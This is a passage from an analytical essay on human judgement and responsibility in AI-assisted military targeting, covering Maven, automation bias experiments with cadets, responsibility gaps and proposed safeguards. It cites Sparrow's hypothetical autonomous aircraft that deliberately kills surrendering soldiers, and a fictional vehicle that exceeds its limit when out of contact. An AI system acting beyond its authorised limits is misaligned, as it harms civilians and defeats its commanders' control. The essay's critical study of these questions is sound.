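This suggests a correction to Schwarz's premise. A system such as Maven reduces an operator's time only indirectly, by letting a command propose far more targets with the same staff. The operator loses time if the command uses that capacity without adding reviewers. Schwarz could reply that armies buy these systems for speed, so they are unlikely to rehire the people whom that speed made unnecessary. This would follow from Anders's principle of maximum performance. Central Command's single remaining civilian-harm specialist is consistent with that reply, but some commanders wanted to keep the teams, so the software did not make the cuts inevitable.

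### Why militaries want to be fast

Delaying a strike can also kill people. A launcher that has just fired at a city may reload and fire again, and its crew will try to move before anyone finds it. An hour of review may then lead to more innocent deaths than it prevents. Planners also wanted the first strikes on Iran to paralyse its forces before they could respond, which might have protected American troops and people in neighbouring countries. The article in War on the Rocks adds that an army whose enemies decide faster may lose, an argument it calls incomplete but not necessarily wrong.

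The reasons for approving targets quickly apply much better to a launcher on the road than to a building that has been in a database for ten years. Surprise requires many strikes to land together, but planners can arrange that after a slow review as well as after a quick one. A command could therefore review moving targets quickly and give fixed ones the hours they need, if it accepted that some fixed targets would not be ready on the first day.

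War on the Rocks argues that Western armies can't keep their present form of human oversight at machine speed and should redesign it, partly by using AI to challenge other AI's recommendations. Its own example counts somewhat against the idea that faster analysis is enough. A commander who has killed coalition troops is about to leave a compound. A strike would be lawful but would wreck secret ceasefire talks, so the person deciding has to weigh the talks against the chance to kill him. Software could set out the precedents faster, but somebody would still need time to think about them.

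### Telling real review from a signature

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a US House of Representatives body that examines human rights, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). According to Oliverio, it heard testimony that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate control. The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and research institutes. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the people who run these systems did not have to respond to the testimony. But the point is hard to dispute, because a click after 20 seconds is recorded in the same way as a click after an hour of study.

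Better records could distinguish the two. At a minimum, a command would need to log when a reviewer opened each target, what the reviewer looked at before deciding, and how old that material was. In the Minab case, the date of the latest image that anyone opened would be more informative than the total review time. The log should also include the label and rank the software gave the target, and the software version, because an investigator who has only the final decision can't tell whether the reviewer agreed with the machine or never thought about it.

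Review times alone can be misleading. A reviewer might leave a file open while on the phone, and an analyst who has watched a site for months may need only a minute to confirm that nothing has changed. An investigator would also need to know how many people were on duty, how long the queue was and what performance targets their superiors had set. If the average review fell from 20 minutes to two as the queue grew, workload would be a more likely explanation than skill.

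Rejections are harder to interpret. A reviewer who never rejects anything may be negligent, or the software may be very good. To tell which, somebody has to re-examine a random sample of its recommendations carefully and estimate how many are wrong. Suppose that 10 per cent are wrong and reviewers reject 1 per cent. Even if every rejection was correct, they caught at most a tenth of the errors:

largest possible share of errors caught = rejection rate ÷ error rate = 1% ÷ 10% = 10%

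An army could make this calculation every week without guessing what the reviewers were thinking, provided that it kept records of the rejected cases as well as the approved ones. The sample would have to include evidence from outside the original database, or the people checking it would repeat mistakes like the one about the school.

Current practice seems to fall well short of this. Hehir reports that the Pentagon, asked about civilian deaths in American strikes in Iraq in 2024, said it wasn't possible to determine whether AI had played a part. If it can't establish that, it probably can't reconstruct what a particular reviewer saw. After the 2021 strike in Kabul, by contrast, investigators could work out what the analysts had seen and assumed.

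The National Archives has told federal agencies to keep AI inputs and results as records when they rely on them for decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. The Office of Rep. Beyer's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), a draft bill from July, would require the Pentagon to identify each commander or operator responsible for a use of force that involves AI. For five years it would also make them verify targets against a secondary source. Verification would have been more useful in Minab than identifying the officer responsible, if the source was independent and recent, because a dated photograph in the school's file might have stopped the strike, whereas an officer's name would show whom to question.

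## Moral judgement and responsibility

Knowing which officer approved a strike is of limited use if that officer was unable to judge it. Schwarz's fifth premise is that people who work with targeting software gradually lose some of their capacity to make such judgements. This is the hardest of her premises to test, because an army's logs of what reviewers clicked cannot show how well they weighed the deaths a strike could cause.

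### Three conditions and one officer

Schwarz uses Fischer and Ravizza's account of moral agency as the capacity to take responsibility as well as to have it. An officer can have responsibility simply because regulations assign it. To take it, the officer must see themselves as a moral agent, know enough to foresee the action's likely effects, and decide by a process that is their own, free of duress and undue influence.

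Suppose an officer has to approve or reject a strike on a launcher beside a warehouse. The officer sees themselves as a moral agent if they think "I am deciding whether to destroy this, along with anyone near it", but not if they think "I am checking that the file is complete", because the strike then seems to be somebody else's act. A command encourages the second attitude if it calls the step "validation" and judges officers by how many files they clear.

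To foresee the effects of a strike, the officer must know whether an empty area on the screen means that nobody is there or that nobody has checked. Some Central Command staff apparently didn't know this before the Minab strike, since they expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

Ownership of a decision is harder to judge. An officer who takes advice can still own the decision, just as a judge persuaded by a barrister still owns the verdict. A reasonable test is whether the officer could explain the decision and would have decided differently on different evidence. An officer whose only reason is that the software ranked the launcher first fails this test. But an order to clear forty files by morning is closer to duress than anything the software does, so even without AI, superiors can prevent an officer from owning the decision.

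### Moral de-skilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor is the main source of the idea of moral de-skilling. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* summarises her view that people cultivate moral judgement through practice, and that it may waste away when checklists, interfaces and prompts take its place. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a related worry, that soldiers who can blame their technology for failures will take less care to prevent them. The two problems differ because this carelessness might end as soon as the excuse disappeared, while a soldier who had lost a skill would need time to relearn it.

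*Tools of war and virtue* illustrates such a skill with a story from Paul Scharre. In 2004 he was with a sniper team on the Afghan border when a girl of five or six came along the trail with some goats. She was scouting for Taliban fighters, which by Scharre's account made her a lawful target. When the team discussed the failed mission afterwards, nobody raised the possibility of shooting her. The soldiers had seen a child, and for them that ruled out shooting, although they understood the law to allow it. An analyst whose screen showed only "enemy spotter" would have had no occasion to use the same judgement. The paper's main concern is that institutions can also cause de-skilling. An army that taught its soldiers to ask only whether a shot was legal might do so without software.

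In 2023 Schwarz and Neil Renic extended the argument from individual skill to restraint in general, claiming that systematic killing with AI targeting tools makes atrocities easier. In *Devalued Humanity*, Schwarz argues that these tools weaken moral agency, and with it restraint, by widening who counts as a target. A system that finds people by their data has to treat them as objects, which she considers already dehumanising.

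This step in the argument has a gap. Schwarz relies on the philosopher David Livingstone Smith, who defines dehumanisation as a way of thinking about other people that precedes violence, not as the violent treatment itself. Software has no attitudes, so by this definition it can't dehumanise anyone unless its users also come to think differently about other people. Users who encounter people only as scores on a list might do so, but that psychological claim needs evidence. Commanders' decisions also explain why the category widens, since they choose the score at which someone becomes a target, as they reportedly did with Lavender.

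### What evidence would show a loss of judgement

A good test would follow two similar groups of targeting officers for a year or two, one working with the software and one without. Researchers would give both groups new cases at the start, middle and end, with the software switched off. Some cases would contain a detail that nobody pointed out, such as a child's bicycle in a yard. The researchers would record who noticed it, who asked for more information and what reasons they gave. Experienced officers and lawyers would rate those reasons without knowing which group they came from.

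If the group using the software got worse at moral judgement and the other group didn't, that would be evidence of de-skilling. Both groups should be tested with the software off, because people who judge badly only while it is running may be deferring to it, with their own judgement intact. The researchers should also check whether a week of practice restores the old standard, because a skill that is only rusty is easier to restore than one that has been lost.

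No published study seems to have measured moral de-skilling in targeting staff. Schwarz and Vallor infer de-skilling from the nature of moral judgement and have not measured it. *Robots in the moral loop* points out that most experiments on machine advice and moral choice cover only short encounters and offer two options.

*The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) comes somewhat closer by comparing military people with different lengths of experience. Junior cadets, senior cadets and privates could give a "victim" painful electric shocks for money, either freely or on the experimenter's orders. But the study involved no AI, and it compared different people at one time, so a difference between junior and senior cadets might reflect who stays in the army as much as how the army changes them. Casner's finding that airline pilots' thinking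 skills had suffered more than their hand-flying makes de-skilling plausible, but navigation is not a moral skill. The fifth premise therefore remains an untested prediction.

### How responsible cadets feel

Researchers have measured how responsible people feel just after deciding with a machine's help. Much of this work comes from the Royal Military Academy in Brussels and its collaborators, including the psychologist Emilie Caspar.

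In a pilot study reported in *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 Belgian cadets played drone operators. Each saw a grid with groups of ten allied soldiers and, in two-thirds of the rounds, one enemy. If the cadet left the enemy alone, five allies would die. An attack would remove the enemy but could kill up to 30 nearby allies, with a probability that depended on their distance. For example, if 20 allies each faced a 40 per cent risk, an attack would kill eight on average, so fewer would die if the cadet held fire.

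The cadets did the task with a simple visual aid, then with an added scale that showed the risk, and with a system that recommended whether to attack. After each block they rated how responsible they felt, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely). The average was 84 with the simple aid, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation, though the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The amount of help had no significant effect on how often they attacked.

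The experiment also indirectly measured the sense of agency, the feeling of causing things by one's own actions. People tend to underestimate the time between a voluntary action and its result, and psychologists treat a larger underestimate as a sign of greater agency. The cadets estimated the delay between their final key press and a tone. The machine's help made no difference to these estimates. In the morally difficult rounds the cadets underestimated the delay less, which suggests less agency, but a later study by the same group, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), found more agency in such rounds. Because two similar experiments produced opposite results, this measure provides only weak evidence.

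*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 cadets and officers in a task where attacks could also harm civilians and infrastructure. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without AI advice, and saw the outcome before rating their responsibility. The average rating was 75.2 without AI advice and 69.1 with it. It was 73.3 when participants had 15 seconds and 70.8 when they had 4. In the morally difficult rounds, the shorter time limit lowered the average from 73.8 to 70.3.

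These effects are statistically significant but small. Six points is 3 per cent of a 200-point scale, whereas ratings in the pilot differed by about 25 points between the most and least help. The pilot's difference may be larger because participants gave one rating at the end of each block, and may have remembered the machine's part as larger than it felt at the time.

People who rate themselves slightly less responsible for a decision aren't necessarily failing morally either, because the rating may be accurate if an adviser contributed. Human orders also reduce people's sense of responsibility. Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain* reports a brain-imaging study in which both civilians and officer cadets showed weaker signs of agency when they harmed someone on command. An officer ordered to strike may therefore feel less responsible before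 any software gives advice.

Restraint depends more on what people do than on how they rate themselves. In *Influence of AI behavior*, cadets worked with an aggressive AI and a conservative one, and the advice affected their choices in the morally difficult rounds. *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint, used dilemmas chosen with the help of five officers who rated 128 situations. Cadets and officers were more likely to make morally questionable choices when the AI recommended them, even when the advice was obviously wrong. Time pressure did not increase this effect. Participants seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI made mistakes, which suggests they hadn't simply handed responsibility to the AI.

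By contrast, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* reports shoot-or-don't-shoot experiments for the Australian Army in which AI advice had no significant effect in simple situations where people trusted their own eyes. This fits the broader finding that people defer less when they can check the evidence. All these experiments measure how advice affects a particular choice, so they can't show whether the capacity to choose well declines over the years.

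### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Their makers and users can't fully predict what they will do, so it seems unfair to hold those people responsible, but a machine can't be responsible either. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons three years later. In his example, which *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* retells, an autonomous aircraft bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and want to surrender. It does so deliberately and for its own reasons, not because of a targeting error. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the programmer, who couldn't foresee what the machine would learn, or the commander, who didn't choose the target. He also thought punishing the machine would be pointless. He concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong, because war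 is only just if somebody can answer for the deaths.

Maven doesn't leave this kind of gap, because it has no reasons of its own and an officer approves each target. The greater danger with decision-support systems may be that the wrong person takes the blame, someone the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator nearest to a failure in a complex system can take the blame, even if they had little control, which protects the system and those who built or bought it.

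Filler adds that senior leaders may benefit from this arrangement because they can plead that they lacked knowledge or control, which leaves junior personnel accountable. The young Patriot lieutenant of 2003 was in a position to become a moral crumple zone, although the official inquiries also blamed the training and the design. Congressman Beyer's proposal to name those responsible could expose the people who set the pace of an operation, or it could single out a junior person who is convenient to blame.

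Responsibility gaps in war are not unique to AI, since often nobody takes the blame for decisions people make. People watched the video and made the decision in the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, and the Pentagon disciplined no one. *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations*, a journal editorial, describes Taylor Smith's proposal to close these gaps by holding groups responsible. A government can admit fault, pay compensation and change its practice without identifying a guilty officer. That would help the victims' families, but it wouldn't ensure that an individual feels the weight of a killing, which Schwarz wants.

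### Whether command responsibility has changed

Filler denies that AI itself creates a responsibility gap. Weapons have never had intentions, so intent has always belonged to the people who authorise force. If nobody answers for a machine's action, an institution has chosen that result or let it happen. He compares the commander with a ship's captain who is asleep when her crew causes a collision. The Navy still relieves her of command, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act properly without her. A commander who delegates a task to software likewise remains responsible for it.

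This is a good answer to who should be held responsible for a strike, but it is less help in deciding whether that person was able to judge it. On that second point, Filler demands more than many armies could deliver. He thinks that using a system nobody can reliably understand in its context is unethical, and that commanders who can't explain when a system is reliable haven't earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. A commander whose software changes every month would struggle to meet that standard. The captain can also drill her crew and replace a bad officer, whereas the commander depends on a company to correct the software.

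Filler and Schwarz agree more than their conclusions suggest. Filler maintains that commanders always have responsibility, while Schwarz doubts that they can always take it. Both fear that people will approve a killing but feel that a procedure was responsible. Filler also acknowledges the risk of de-skilling but doesn't think it justifies refusing AI. He argues that a commander who rejects a more precise system in favour of a slower, less discriminating human process accepts deaths that the machine might have prevented, and is no more innocent than one who trusts a machine too much.

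### Operators who feel too much

In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, argues that operators may become morally enmeshed with an autonomous weapon and feel responsible for what it does, even for acts they neither chose nor could have stopped. He challenges the assumption that machines distance people from killing. Feeling responsible in this way could lead to moral injury, the lasting guilt, shame or loss of trust that people may suffer after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something they believe to be wrong.

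Alexander draws first on the philosopher Bruno Latour, who treated a person and a tool as a single actor. A chimpanzee with a stick can reach a banana that neither could reach alone. Alexander also cites bomb-disposal crews in Iraq and Afghanistan who named their robots, held something like funerals for them and occasionally risked their own lives to protect them. Alexander's best argument comes from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child who runs into the road. We would think it odd if the driver felt no worse than a bystander. Similarly, an operator might feel terrible about a machine's unlawful killing even if nobody else blamed them.

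Studies of drone crews are more relevant than the bomb-disposal evidence, which is about affection for a robot rather than guilt for what a robot has done. One study that Alexander cites found no significant difference in mental-health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, but others found more symptoms in drone crews. According to the NATO Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence's *Drones and the psyche*, operators may watch someone's daily routine for a long time, then see the effects of the strike as it happens. Physical distance evidently doesn't guarantee emotional distance. But drone crews make or carry out the decision themselves, whereas an analyst who approves targets from a list may never see any of them again. Alexander acknowledges that no data yet exist on the operators of autonomous weapons.

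Enmeshment and lower felt responsibility could occur in the same person at different times. Participants in the Belgian experiments gave their ratings within seconds or minutes of a decision, while moral injury can surface years later, as it seems to have done in Anders's bomber pilot. This would be the worst combination, because the operator would feel too little responsibility before the strike to show restraint and too much afterwards, when it could no longer prevent the deaths.

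### Software that forbids a strike

Software might supply some of the restraint that operators could lose. In the late 2000s the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each attack an autonomous weapon proposes before it can fire. The governor tests the attack against rules drawn from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. The attack can proceed only if no rule forbids it and at least one requires it. The governor then looks for the weapon and approach that would cause the least harm to civilians, and blocks the attack if the harm would still be excessive. Arkin argued that a machine without fear, anger or an instinct for self-preservation might eventually obey the law better than soldiers do.

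Schwarz objects to giving software moral tasks of this kind because moral action sometimes means doing what no program would suggest, out of pity or forgiveness. She argues that humans learn this through their relations with other people, so moral agency must rest entirely with humans. For example, a governor that enforced the law as Scharre describes it would have let the team shoot the girl with the goats. A programmer could add a rule against shooting children, but somebody would first have to think of it, and the next hard case would be different. Filler similarly argues that supporters of morally superior machines mistake consistency for morality.

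A governor that could only forbid attacks would avoid much of this criticism. The soldier would still have to decide whether to shoot and could show more mercy than the rules required. The functions that Palantir added after Minab, which check for grounds to disqualify a target, serve a small part of this purpose. But people might treat the absence of a veto as permission, especially if the component is called an ethical governor.

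### A machine that errs less often than any soldier

The record of people fighting without AI gives some support to Arkin's hope. In 1968 American soldiers murdered hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, and no equipment fault explains it. Careful soldiers also make mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour battle in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close. He gave the order to fire, and his men hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

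Ramos took responsibility in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, but he had still been wrong. He thinks AI that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have helped. However, he opposes letting a machine make the final decision in ground combat because it can't judge intent and context as a person can. This objection depends on what machines can do, so it leaves open whether a machine that judged intent and context better should make that decision.

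Suppose that the best soldiers strike someone they shouldn't in 20 of every 1,000 attacks, that a machine choosing targets by itself does so in only five, and that everyone trusts these figures. Using the machine would then prevent 15 wrongful strikes in every 1,000 attacks. Objections based on its inaccuracy would fail, but several others would remain.

Whether a machine makes fewer errors than soldiers depends on what counts as an error. If an error means an unlawful strike, killing the girl with the goats wouldn't be one on Scharre's account of the law. The machine could therefore have the better record and still kill many people whom soldiers would have spared. To rule this out, the error figures would have to include failures of mercy, and people don't agree on what those are.

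A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. If the machine is so quick and cheap that the army makes 10,000 attacks with it instead of 1,000 with soldiers, it will make 50 wrongful strikes where the soldiers would have made 20. This is the most practical form of Renic and Schwarz's worry, and it would apply even if every operator remained as humane as before. A government could address this worry by limiting the number of attacks or the kinds of people who count as targets.

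The responsibility gap would mostly close. Matthias's argument depends on machines whose behaviour nobody can predict, but a commander who used this machine would know to expect about five wrongful strikes in every thousand. The commander couldn't say which five, but we hold generals responsible for artillery bombardments they order in much the same position. The commander might not feel responsible, though, since one decision to switch the machine on might lead to a thousand strikes that nobody had pictured.

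De-skilling would matter less to the people under attack, because the machine would no longer depend on soldiers' judgement about individual targets. It would still matter for the decisions people kept, such as whether to fight, whom to treat as an enemy and when to stop. Officers who had never had to weigh a single death might be worse at making these decisions, which can involve thousands of deaths.

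The objection from dignity also still stands. In Filler's account, dying at the hands of another person is a tragedy, but many people think it an indignity when an algorithm "processes" someone to death, because no human has recognised the victim as human. Those who judge actions by their results reply that saving lives matters more. A distant gun crew doesn't recognise its victims either, but somebody chose the crew's target and could have spared it, whereas nobody considers the machine's individual targets. Still, rejecting the machine on this ground means accepting 15 more wrongful strikes in every thousand attacks, and most of the people who would be harmed have no say in that choice.

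## Ways to fit the machine to human judgement

Few armies will give up targeting software to protect their enemies' dignity, so most proposals keep the software and change what it shows, how people train with it, or how many targets one person has to judge. These measures are meant to adapt the machine, and the command that runs it, to operators, instead of leaving operators to become co-machinistic by adapting to the machine. No single measure restores every condition of meaningful human control.

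### Showing where the software is unsure

An analyst who sees only a box and a label can't tell a confident detection from a doubtful one. Showing the uncertainty of each detection would give the analyst that information. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), cites studies in which showing uncertainty improved people's performance, including when they had to take over from the system.

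Puscas doubts that showing the analyst a percentage helps much. If the screen gives an 87 per cent probability that a target is legitimate, the analyst still has to decide whether 87 is enough and what the other 13 per cent means. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) describes a deeper problem in *Meaningful human command*. When a sensor shows 95 per cent confidence that an object is an enemy lorry, the figure measures how well the image fits the sensor's model. In fog, or when the enemy has set up cardboard cut-outs of wheels to fool the sensor, the figure could still be 95 per cent with no lorry there.

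It would therefore be more useful to show reasons for doubt, such as the age of the latest image. Software can easily display an image's date, though it can't detect every reason to distrust its output.

Explanations of how the software reached its result have a mixed record. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research suggesting that they can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. An outline around the missile tube, which an analyst can check at a glance, may therefore help more than a fluent written explanation. Puscas adds that explanations can increase the workload when time is short. If a system ever became fully transparent, people might also blame its errors entirely on the operator who had seen the explanation.

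The screen can also give the analyst something to look for. Puscas cites a British defence study that suggests making operators search for defined objects or examine anomalies, because active searching keeps them engaged. A targeting analyst might have to look for signs of civilian life in the parts of an image where the software has drawn no box. Unlike warnings about doubtful labels, this would address errors of omission.

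Puscas writes about autonomous weapons and takes many of her lessons from cars, but better screens may matter even more for analysts. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that the way a system frames a choice and people's tendency to look for confirmation strongly affect how they use decision-support software. These two factors may have no effect on a weapon that defends against incoming missiles by itself.

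### Looking before the label appears

A stronger measure is to withhold the software's answer at first. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt a quick judgement and make people reason. In medicine, for example, doctors may have to consider an alternative before they accept a diagnosis. For a target list, the procedure might be:

1. The analyst looks at the raw image and records what is there.
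2. The software reveals its label and rank, along with any evidence against them.
3. The analyst names at least one other thing that the object could be.
4. The analyst approves or rejects the target, and gives a written reason either way.

The last step protects the power to intervene, because rejecting a target takes no more effort than approving it.

*AI Watchdog* reports that forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on AI when they had to consider why its suggestion might be wrong. But the most effective measures were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

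Forcing functions don't always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly on participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. This is worrying because judging a person's dangerousness from a file is more like rating suspected militants than recognising a lorry. Committing to an answer first didn't stop Holbrook's participants from deferring to the robot either, but they couldn't look at the images again, whereas an analyst usually could.

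Kahn and colleagues note that little behavioural research exists on automation bias in military settings, so it is hard to predict how well these measures would work on targeting staff. One likely failure is that staff will be writing a stock phrase as their reason by the fortieth file of the day.

### Training on failures, and the handler

Operators also need to know where a system is weakest. One expert Puscas interviewed said that engineers tend to highlight where a system works best and find it hard to be open about its weaknesses. Operators bring habits from older interfaces too. A system that keeps learning may behave differently in the field than it did in training.

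An instructor could give analysts a mixture of cases that the current version of the system gets right and wrong, and tell them the answers immediately. This would help with training and predictability. Shaw and Nave's experiment with feedback and money is mildly encouraging. But Puscas warns that long periods of supervision increase error rates even among people an army has carefully selected and trained.

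*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) proposes giving this knowledge to a specialist, whose role resembles that of a soldier who handles a combat assault dog. The soldier can't explain what goes on in the dog's head but has worked with it long enough to sense when it may misbehave. An AI system's handler would start working with it while engineers were still training it, study the data and its mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, an officer would give the handler a task. The handler would judge whether using the system there was lawful, and could halt a strike. Afterwards, the handler would help diagnose faults and have a say in any retraining.

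This would improve predictability, accountability and the power to intervene, because a known person would understand the system's behaviour and could refuse to use it. Wood calls the proposal a sketch and supports it with the analogy with dogs rather than with trials.

Wood acknowledges the analogy's limits. One dog's mistake affects the people near it, but a fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once. Soldiers may also grow too attached to a machine, so Wood suggests pairing the handler with the program, which can move to another vehicle if the enemy destroys the first. Wood also wants handlers to see the AI as a teammate, despite the objections to that word, but the job could exist without that view.

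A handler's intuition depends on feedback. A dog handler sees immediately whom the dog has bitten, while a targeting specialist may never learn who was in a building. If the Pentagon fields new models as quickly as it intends, the handler may have to get used to a new one every few months. A junior handler would also find it hard to stop a general's operation, and could easily take the blame for it.

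### Limits fixed before the operation

Some systems act too fast for anyone to follow, and others do so little for so long that their operators lose concentration. People can still decide beforehand what such systems may do. Devitt proposes doing this through an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients record the treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide.

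The commander prepares the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. In simulation, they slow down a fast system to work through each decision and speed up a slow one to stay alert. They then write down which missions the system may carry out and under what conditions, which risks the commander accepts, and who is responsible for what. The system acts within these limits and keeps records for later review. This gives people time to think before the action, when they can still get good information, and makes clear who authorised what.

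Devitt concedes that medical directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes in ways that are hard to foresee. She replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it can't change its mind or depart from what its directive authorises. But circumstances can still change, and a machine that follows an outdated directive perfectly may kill the wrong people.

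In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use Devitt's term for a somewhat different idea. They start from "mission command", in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. They think the usual standard of control slows armies and relies too heavily on communication links that an enemy can jam.

A fictional story illustrates this. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle, and tells it to report any change of route that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves the change when the vehicle is already on its way.

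Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is. But the vehicle relaxed its limit just when nobody could enforce it. If a loitering munition did the same with a limit on civilian harm, approving the change afterwards would give the commander no control. A directive for weapons therefore has to separate preferences, which the system may trade off, from limits it can't exceed. It should also make the system hold its fire if it needs permission and can't reach anyone.

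A directive on target lists could require a recent image of every fixed site and set a minimum score for treating a person as a target. Putting that minimum in writing would make it harder for a commander to lower it because the list had run short.

### A limit on each reviewer's workload

The most direct way to give reviewers time is to limit how many targets each of them may decide on. A command would establish how long a proper review takes for each type of target. If a review takes 20 minutes, an eight-hour shift allows 24 reviews, or about 20 with breaks. The software would stop sending files to anyone who had reached the limit, and a commander who wanted more strikes would have to find more reviewers.

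The evidence for such a limit is indirect. Shaw and Nave's participants corrected fewer of the chatbot's errors when time was short, but no published trial seems to have tested a workload limit on targeting staff. Such a limit is also easy to get around, because reviewers can leave a file open for 20 minutes without studying it, and a commander can count five buildings as one target.

### Which judgements stay human, and who checks

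War on the Rocks urges allied governments to agree on which judgements should stay human before they fully integrate AI into targeting. It cites British doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. No fixed rule settles the policy adviser's question, so it is a good candidate for a human decision, as is the question of how many civilian deaths a strike could justify.

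Such an agreement can fail through what the article calls the "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. The commander may then still make the final judgement, but with very little left to decide. To check for this, a command could have someone review a random sample of the items the software ranked low or left out.

The article also suggests a "red team" AI that continuously tests targeting recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This could supply the contrary evidence for analysts to consider, but only if it used different data from the targeting system. Two programs using the same database would both have treated the school in Minab as a military site.

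Logs of who saw what are useful only if somebody examines them. Auditors from outside the chain of command could review a few decisions each week and report what they found to both the analysts and the engineers. They could also plant test cases, as airport security does when it inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners immediately whether they missed one. This would give analysts feedback they seldom get in war, though the command would have to make sure that a planted target could never be passed to a weapon.

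### Redesigning one analyst's job

Suppose software sends 200 ranked targets a day to a military command, each review now takes five minutes, and everyone works eight-hour shifts. The times in the table are assumptions, but they allow a rough comparison of staff hours.

| Measure, added in turn | Time needed | Extra staff-hours a day | People needed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present review | 5 minutes per target | – | 2.1 |
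| Show doubts and image dates | 1 minute per target | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Look first, then give a reason | 6 minutes per target | 20 | 5 |
| Check for contrary evidence in a recent, independent image | 8 minutes per target | 26.7 | 8.3 |
| Limit of 20 targets per shift | Breaks for each analyst | 13.3 | 10 |
| Ten planted test cases a day | Each counts towards the limit of 20 | 4 | 10.5 |
| Training on failures | One shift in ten for each analyst | 9.3 | 11.7 |
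| One handler | One shift a day | 8 | 12.7 |
| Audit of ten random decisions | 2 hours each | 20 | 15.2 |

Six people might also need a week before the operation to prepare an advance directive. Agreeing on which judgements stay human would mostly take senior officials' time.

The command would need 16 people instead of three, which is still a small number compared with the staff that Maven appeared to save in the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises. If the command kept three analysts and applied the limit, they could decide on 60 targets a day, and the other 140 would have to wait.

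In the case of the launcher beside the warehouse, two of the measures would probably help most. An analyst who looked at the raw image first might notice washing on a line before the label drew attention to the lorry, and a recent image might show the family. A percentage would add little, because the software was right about the launcher.

If the launcher is about to fire, a 20-minute review may take too long. The directive could allow a shorter review for targets like this, but the commander would have to define them narrowly in advance, or most targets would soon count as urgent.

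### Redesign or a ban

Schwarz keeps meaningful human control as a legal standard, but someone who shares her doubts about it might conclude that redesign is a distraction and that states should ban the systems. They might add that forcing functions are a kind of checklist, and Vallor fears that checklists, among other things, will replace moral judgement.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish a legal duty to keep meaningful human control over individual attacks from a pre-emptive ban. An army that can show that people control a weapon may keep it under such a duty, but not under a ban, however well the army has trained its staff.

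A ban has the great advantage of not depending on tired people to follow a procedure properly every night. But a ban on autonomous weapons would not apply to an analyst who approves each target. War on the Rocks points out that regulating a judgement inside a process is much harder than regulating a physical weapon. An army could give up Maven and run a similar ranking on other software.

States could still ban particular uses. The measures in the table work best when an analyst can check the software's output against something visible, such as a lorry or a playground. They help much less with software that rates people as suspected militants, because a photograph rarely shows whether someone belongs to an armed group and reviewers seldom learn whether a rating was right. Among decision-support systems, Schwarz's argument best supports a ban on this kind of software. It also supports a ban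 on munitions that search a busy road for hours, since a better screen can't help an operator who has lost contact with the weapon.

### Whether the measures would survive a rival

Competition could weaken these measures. Devitt quotes the American arms company Anduril, which advertises software that lets soldiers "move with machine speed". Hepworth and colleagues prefer command to control partly because it helps an army decide faster than its enemy. If a rival takes five minutes over each target, a force that takes 20 minutes will come under pressure to hurry.

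Measures that take time during the fighting, such as having reviewers look before the label appears, would probably be dropped first. Training, directives and audits cost money but don't delay strikes, so they are more likely to be kept. Extra reviewers can prevent a queue, but each target would still take 15 minutes longer, which matters mainly for targets that can move.

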